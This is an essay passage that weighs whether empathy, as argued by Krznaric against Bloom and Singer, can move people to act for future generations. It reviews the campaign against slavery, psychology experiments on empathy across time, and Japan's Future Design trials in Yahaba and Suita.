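Bloom said in his talk that on problems such as climate change "empathy is just silent", because nobody can point to a particular victim. He thinks people can still feel compassion for those not yet born. By compassion he means caring about others without sharing their feelings, and he thinks it can apply to millions of people at once. He accepts that someone could imagine a particular future person, but when the interviewer Sarabyn asked whether we could train ourselves to do this, he said that imaginary cases affect us far less than real ones. He added that even a perfect empathiser would not learn from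 empathy that a hundred thousand lives matter more than a thousand.

Empathy could even work against future people. In New Matilda's *Roman Krznaric And The Besieged Idea Of Empathy*, Max Chalmers quotes Bloom's complaint that concern for specific individuals today leads us to neglect later crises. Chalmers gives the example of power-station workers who would lose their jobs in a move to renewable energy. We can see and hear from these workers, but most of the people climate change will harm don't exist yet.

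Compassion, Bloom's alternative to empathy, has a weakness too. He says almost nobody cares about global warming at a gut level. If so, compassion has not yet moved many people to act for future generations either. The research he cites in its favour, on meditation and kindness to strangers, is about helping people who are already alive.

### Whether cognitive empathy escapes these criticisms

Krznaric agrees that we should save the eight children, but replies that Bloom and Singer attack affective empathy and neglect cognitive empathy, which he credits with the victory over slavery. He put this to Singer in June 2015 at a public event in Blackwell's Bookshop in Oxford. *Welcome to the Empathy Wars (or Why Peter Singer is Wrong)* reports that Singer argued there for an ethics led by rational thinking. In the openDemocracy essay, Krznaric adds that when he raised the slavery case, Singer hesitated,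 then said that it was a good example and that cognitive empathy "can make a difference". Krznaric's account is the only source for this remark. The concession is also limited, because Singer could accept that cognitive empathy helped to end slavery and still think that reason should decide whom to help.

Bloom answers that cognitive empathy is a form of intelligence, and that it serves con men and torturers as well as kind people. Krznaric accepts that it can serve psychopaths too. In *The Empathy Effect* he criticises companies that train sales staff to see things as their customers do, which he describes as stepping into people's shoes "in order to sell them another pair".

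Current Affairs' *Empathy Probably a Good Thing* (2017) replies that Bloom's point hardly matters, because those who recommend cognitive empathy also recommend compassion. This is a fair defence of Krznaric as a moral adviser, but it also means conceding much of Bloom's case, because the good intentions then come from compassion and cognitive empathy provides the understanding.

Batson's waiting-list experiment is a bigger problem for Krznaric. He cites Batson's experiment with the bereaved woman in favour of perspective-taking, but the people who wanted to move Sheri Summers up the list had followed much the same instruction as the students in that experiment. If the bereaved-woman experiment supports cognitive empathy, the waiting-list experiment shows that cognitive empathy can be unfair in the same way as affective empathy. Krznaric says the two kinds are closely intertwined in practice,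 so he can't easily attribute the help to one and the bias to the other.

Krznaric has a better answer on distance and prejudice. He points out that we walk past homeless people on our own street yet care about an earthquake victim abroad after hearing her interviewed. The abolitionists made people care about strangers across an ocean, so bias is a reason to direct empathy more deliberately. Peterson, in *Empathy as Virtue versus Empathy as Fixed Trait*, supports him with recent studies in which people's empathic reactions changed with learning and circumstances. This answers the charge that empathy must favour people like us, but it does less to show that empathy can account for how many people are affected. For that we need arithmetic and a principle that each life counts equally.

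Bloom also argues, in a passage from the book quoted in Malik's *A World with Too Little Empathy* (2017), that whether we feel empathy for someone depends on "prior decisions about who to worry about", and that those decisions are already moral ones. This seems right about the people who start campaigns. An abolitionist had to think that slaves mattered before he printed a poster about them. But many people who saw the poster had made no such decision, and the poster may have changed their minds.

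### Who can speak for future people

Former slaves told British audiences what had happened to them, and slaves in Jamaica rebelled, but people who haven't been born yet can do neither. Krznaric told Two Pages with MBS that future people can't throw themselves in front of the King's horse like a suffragette or block an Alabama bridge like civil rights marchers, so others must find ways to bring their voices into today's decisions.

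Some of the British campaign's methods can work without the victims' participation. A poster can show a flooded city, and consumers can boycott oil companies as British consumers once boycotted slave-grown sugar. Hochschild told Majmurek that his last four or five invitations to speak about *Bury the Chains* had come from groups fighting climate change, and he agreed that they could use the abolitionists' organising techniques.

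Testimony is harder to replace, because no one can report what life is like in 2150. People who already suffer from climate change can, however, describe harms that future people will also face. As an example of empathy in campaigning, Krznaric cites Yeb Saño, a Philippine delegate who went on hunger strike at the climate talks in Warsaw in November 2013 after a typhoon struck his country. Saño could speak with authority about the typhoon, and he held back tears as he did so.

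Krznaric also suggests that companies give board seats to representatives of future generations. A representative could object when a board ignores long-term damage, and with a veto she could stop the board. However, she would argue from forecasts and principles, and the people she represents could never dismiss her. Her presence might remind the other directors that future people will exist, but it might not help them imagine any of those people's lives.

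Nobody can revolt for the unborn as the Jamaican slaves revolted for themselves. The slaves made slavery dangerous and expensive to maintain, and future people can't put that kind of pressure on us. Living activists can strike, sue and block roads for them, but they can also give up. Laws that give future people's representatives real powers could partly replace the resistance that victims mounted against slavery, but present-day voters would have to pass those laws first.

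Voters' own interests also matter. Hochschild contrasts Britain, where slavery was 3,000 miles away, with the United States, where slave owners persuaded other white people that freed slaves would compete for their jobs. Many Britons could oppose slavery without expecting to lose much. Cutting emissions requires more of the public, because people will notice the effects on their fuel bills, travel and sometimes jobs.

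### Power and institutions

Even widespread empathy may change nothing if powerful people profit from the way things are. Chalmers worries that empathy draws attention to individuals and away from the social structures that keep them poor, and that governments can hide people from view, as Australia did with refugees in its offshore camps. Malik similarly says that Bloom and Singer's preferred remedy, well-chosen charity, neglects the policies and social relations that cause poverty. A critic concerned about power therefore has no obvious reason to side with Bloom and Singer.

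Krznaric replies that empathy is "necessary but not sufficient for change". He expects climate negotiators to put short-term national interests before future generations, and he says the people at the top of powerful institutions often have the least empathy. He told New Matilda that social movements must still challenge structures through collective action. Empathy can help them do this by building solidarity among supporters and showing them how their opponents think. He says his interviews with Guatemala's oligarchs made him wiser about what might change the country.

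Empathy is clearly not sufficient, but calling it "necessary" is too strong. The shoguns in Krznaric's own 2008 essay replanted Japan's forests for the sake of their heirs, and the slaves who rebelled in Jamaica wanted their own freedom. Empathy may still be necessary for a mass movement on behalf of strangers, and this narrower claim fits the British case well.

Bloom thinks institutions correct bias better than good intentions do. He told Kirkpatrick that when orchestras began to hold auditions behind a screen, the gap between men and women disappeared without the judges having to become fairer people. This is close to the second half of Krznaric's model, in which laws protect a group regardless of how anyone feels about it.

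Krznaric's later work gives more attention to power. In *History for Tomorrow* (2024), he returns to slavery in a chapter on fossil fuels, subtitled "Rebel Movements and the Power of Disobedience". He begins with the West India Interest, the planters' lobby, which in 1823 set up a fund of £20,000 a year to publish pro-slavery propaganda. The lobby was most effective when it admitted that slavery was morally questionable but called for a gradual end to it. One writer in 1824 proposed 1860 as the earliest safe date. People who accepted this argument could feel for the slaves and still leave them enslaved for another generation. In his introduction, Krznaric asks what the slave uprisings can teach us about giving up fossil fuels.

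## What experiments and role-play show about empathy with future people

Psychologists can test the effect of empathy on a small scale by telling two groups the same story and changing one instruction, as Dan Batson did with his recording of the bereaved woman. This kind of comparison is impossible for the campaign against slavery, because nobody can rerun it with the empathy removed.

Later research has made it less clear why the students who imagined her feelings offered more help. In *Perspective-taking with affected others to promote climate change mitigation*, Koessler, Heinz and Engel (2023) describe work by McAuliffe and colleagues, including a meta-analysis, which suggests that telling people to imagine someone's feelings may not raise their concern, and that telling them to stay objective may lower it. If so, Batson's students might have felt just as much for the woman without any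 prompting. That fits Krznaric's view that humans are naturally empathic, but it weakens the case for perspective-taking exercises.

The bereaved woman was also alive and could describe her situation. Krznaric cites another experiment, a little closer to the problem of the unborn, in which the psychologist Wesley Schultz showed people pictures of hikers, wild animals and animals being harmed, such as an otter in an oil spill. Environmental concern was highest among those who imagined how the suffering animals felt. Like the unborn, an otter can't describe its situation. People can evidently feel concern for a being they can't talk to, although the otter, unlike a person born in 2150, already exists.

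### Taking a future victim's perspective

Drawing on a 2014 review by the psychologist Sabine Pahl and her colleagues, Krznaric says that perspective-taking is among the most effective ways to make people act on the future effects of climate change. Pahl and Bauer had already tested the idea in *Overcoming the Distance* (2013), where they showed participants a slideshow about a young woman in the future whose life suffers from environmental damage. Participants who took her perspective had stronger intentions to act, spent more time with information materials and collected more brochures than those in two control groups.

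This is direct evidence that imagining a future person can change behaviour, but picking up a brochure takes almost no effort. Koessler and colleagues also note that the psychological studies in this field used fairly small samples of students. In April 2020 they ran a more demanding experiment, in which they gave 557 people in Germany an interview with a flood victim, either Paul Weber from a small German town or Samudra Sudarshan from a town of similar size in eastern India. Half the participants concentrated on the victim's thoughts and feelings, then wrote him a letter as a friend. The other half stayed objective and wrote a neutral news report. Afterwards they could all give up to €5 of their €10 fee to a climate charity, ask for a link to a petition, and rate twelve climate policies, including a carbon tax and a ban on domestic flights.

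Perspective-taking made no significant difference to any of these, whichever victim people read about. It did make them care more about the victim's wellbeing, but this doesn't seem to have made them more willing to pay for a remedy, perhaps because one person's donation does so little to prevent floods.

The timing may have mattered, since the first wave of COVID-19 gave people plenty of other suffering to think about. Both victims were also living people, so the study tests empathy across space rather than time, though it's hard to see why the same exercise would work better for an unborn victim. In Krznaric's favor, participants who generally felt more concern for others, as measured by a standard questionnaire, were also more likely to donate, to ask for the petition and to approve of the policies. His six habits are meant to build this disposition over years, which a single online session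 doesn't test.

### How much less people feel for future sufferers

In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno (2024) asked whether people feel less for someone who suffers in the future than for someone who suffers in the same way today. They ran four experiments with 4,698 people in the United States. In the first, participants read about Mary, who trips on her daily jog and breaks her ankle. Half read that this happened in 2022, and half that it happened in 2047. Participants then rated how distressed they felt from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In the last two experiments, participants also rated their concern, and the sufferer lived 200 years in the future, too far ahead to be their child or grandchild.

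| Experiment | Participants | What they imagined | Years ahead | Drop in empathy (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 399 | Mary breaks her ankle | 25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 672 | Mary wheezes and struggles for breath on a walk | 25 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2,448 | Somebody has a respiratory illness | 200 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1,179 | Mary has respiratory symptoms | 200 | 0.40* |

*Compared with two other groups together, as explained below.

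Here *d* is the difference between the groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the third experiment, average empathy was 6.03 for a present sufferer and 5.33 for one in 200 years. In his essay for the magazine Psyche, *The empathy gap that is imperilling future generations*, Coleman puts the drop at 8 to 16 per cent, depending on how far ahead the sufferer lives. However, the experiments with the longer time gap also used a different measure, so they don't isolate the effect of distance in time.

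Participants in the first two experiments also rated how much pain Mary was in, and the date made no significant difference to their ratings. They rated the future Mary's pain slightly lower both times, so a small difference may exist, but it would be only about half the size of the drop in distress. Judging somebody's pain is a simple kind of cognitive empathy, while distress is closer to affective empathy. Participants understood the future Mary about equally well but felt less for her. This is a difficulty for Krznaric, who expects taking someone's perspective to produce concern for them.

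The second experiment has a more encouraging result. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that we should value the lives of people born in 25, 50 or 100 years as much as lives today. Those who had imagined the future Mary averaged 4.33, against 3.81 for those who had imagined her in the present. The group that imagined the future Mary had also felt less distress, so distress can't explain why they valued future people more. Perhaps picturing one future person simply reminded them that such people will exist.

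Participants also chose between treating three people now and 300 people in fifty years, on a scale where 4 was neutral. The average answer was 3.20, which leans towards the three. Imagining the future Mary moved people some way towards the 300. This only partly answers Bloom's charge that empathy ignores numbers, because a choice between three people and 300 should not be close.

The third experiment involved real money. Participants could give any share of $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution, and the researchers carried out the decisions of five people drawn at random. The average gift was $10.50 when the charity was described as helping people alive today, and $9.89, or 6 per cent less, when it was described as helping people 200 years from now. In a statistical analysis, lower empathy accounted for the whole difference. But participants rated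 their empathy after deciding what to give, so some who had given little may have reported little empathy in order to seem consistent.

The last experiment tested whether vivid imagining could close the gap. One group spent thirty seconds picturing the future Mary in as much detail as possible, including the expression on her face and the sounds she was making. This raised their empathy to the level that another group felt for Mary in the present. Coleman writes that vivid imagining "eliminated the empathy gap", but no group imagined the *present* Mary as vividly. Doing so might have raised empathy for her too and left the gap unchanged. The experiment also didn't ask for donations.

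Much like Krznaric, Coleman recommends films, books and speeches that show relatable people facing future problems in detail. He also suggests that charities working for the future should stress their benefits to people alive today. That may well raise more money, but it doesn't rely on empathy through time. He expects the real gap to be larger than the one he measured, because we usually talk about "future generations" rather than a single person like Mary. He wonders whether parents, or people in cultures that honour later generations, would show a smaller gap.

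### Wanting to be remembered well

Krznaric's birthday exercise uses two different motives: feeling for Mary and wanting her to think well of you. His legacy mindset relies mainly on the desire to be thought well of, which some experiments have tested more directly.

In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), Zaval, Markowitz and Weber had some participants write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. These participants then gave more to an environmental charity than a control group did. They also reported stronger intentions to protect the environment and a stronger belief in climate change.

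Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven ways to encourage climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants wrote to a child they were close to about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. The child would read the letter 25 years later, as an adult. This letter, which resembles the birthday exercise, raised support for climate policies by 2.6 per cent, more than any other method. But none of the eleven methods made people do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees.

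The wish for a good legacy has slightly better support than perspective-taking as a way to increase giving. Writing the essay on being remembered increased donations, whereas Koessler and colleagues found that perspective-taking did not, and Coleman and DeSteno did not test whether vivid imagining would. Perspective-taking has better evidence for changing how people feel about future sufferers. But these experiments don't compare the two directly, and they don't separate them cleanly, because anyone who writes about what future generations will remember has to think about future generations.

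### How Future Design works

Future Design, the Japanese practice that Krznaric often cites, involves groups and takes longer than the exercises described so far, which people do alone in minutes. Its founder, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, lives in Kochi, where he expects a huge earthquake within decades. In *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022) he complains that nobody there is preparing the infrastructure for it.

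His method gives some participants the role of an "imaginary future generation". According to 2025 slides on the Science Council of Japan's website, participants imagine that they have travelled to a future year at their present age, then look back at today and give advice. The slides link this to the psychological concept of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think, so the designers do have something like cognitive empathy in mind. In the original version, some residents play the future generation, others speak for the present, and the two sides negotiate a plan.

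Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea on 180 students, who were split into groups of three and arranged in chains of five groups. Each group in turn had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money among its members. The first group could take 3,600 yen with option A or 2,700 yen with option B. Each time a group chose A, both options shrank by 900 yen for every later group in the chain. A chain would earn 13,500 yen in total if every group chose B, but only 9,000 yen if every group chose A, with nothing for the fifth group.

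In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, although her own pay still came from her own group's money. Sixty per cent of these groups (21 of 35) chose B, compared with 28 per cent of the groups without a representative (7 of 25). The other two members of the groups with a representative also spoke in favour of B more often than people in the other groups. A representative made the most difference where few members were already inclined to share.

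The effect is large, but it may have little to do with empathy. The representative was told whom to negotiate for but wasn't asked to imagine anyone's life, and the instructions mentioned only "subgroups", not generations. A duty to speak for absent people may be enough to produce the effect. The absent people were also fellow students who would soon be in the same room. Each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups had chosen, so one generous choice may have encouraged the next.

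### Yahaba and Suita

The town of Yahaba, in north-eastern Japan, first used Future Design with its residents in 2015, to plan for 2060. Groups representing the present and future generations worked separately, then negotiated at the fifth session. More than half of the ideas in the agreed plan came from the future groups, according to slides published by the Tokyo Foundation (2019). In interviews afterwards, people who had played the future generation described having both viewpoints in mind side by side. They also said they kept thinking as future people in daily life and enjoyed it. These interviews are the best evidence that Future Design involves perspective-taking, though they rely on the participants' own accounts.

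For a second exercise in 2017, the town drew 1,000 residents at random from its register and took the first 26 who volunteered. These volunteers were probably keener on planning than their neighbours. This time everybody took both roles.

According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Yahaba held monthly workshops from 2008 where residents learned about the waterworks and talked with officials as equals. Ritsuji Yoshioka, an official who worked on the scheme, recalls in *Future Design Applied in the Town of Yahaba in Iwate Prefecture* (2019) that workshops included tours of purification plants and tastings. In the 2011 financial year, before anyone role-played a future generation, the residents themselves proposed higher water charges. So information and discussion can persuade people to pay more for the long term. The ministry says these residents still started from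 present problems, and that Future Design changed the starting point.

*Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception* (Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey conducted without group discussion in Suita, a city of about 380,000 near Osaka. More than a third of the city's water pipes had passed their intended life of 40 years. The survey went to 2,000 randomly chosen households and received 696 valid replies. Residents answered questions about water policy first as themselves and then as members of a future generation, or at least from both points of view. In the future role, they were more willing to accept higher charges and a regional merger of water services.

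This shows that the role can change people's answers when they fill in a form alone. But because each person answered from both viewpoints, respondents could easily guess that the researchers hoped for a difference. They also didn't have to pay the higher bills they agreed to in the role. The effect on support for higher charges was particularly strong among people who pictured a bleak future for Suita. They may have felt for its residents, or just concluded that a city in decline will need better pipes.

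A study could separate these explanations by giving two groups of role-players the same facts and discussion time, but telling one group only to defend future residents' interests and asking the other to imagine those residents' lives. If the second group made better long-term plans, empathy would be part of the reason.

### Whether the remedies are practical

Some reviewers of *The Good Ancestor* complained that its remedies are far from current politics. Future Design answers part of this complaint well, because a town can adopt it without giving the unborn legal rights or changing how anyone votes. According to Osaka University, the town of Yahaba used it in 2019 for its comprehensive plan, the town's main administrative plan. Fuchigami and colleagues list other uses in disaster prevention, renewable energy and waste management. In *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water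 supply*, Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues ran a deliberation experiment with policymakers in one municipality. In *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to rice policy seen from 2050.

Water pipes are a fairly easy case, however, because the residents who pay for them also drink the water, and some expect their children to stay in the town. When a country cuts its emissions, most of the people who benefit live in other countries. A national government would also have to defend the cost to millions of voters who had not taken part in a role-play set in 2060.
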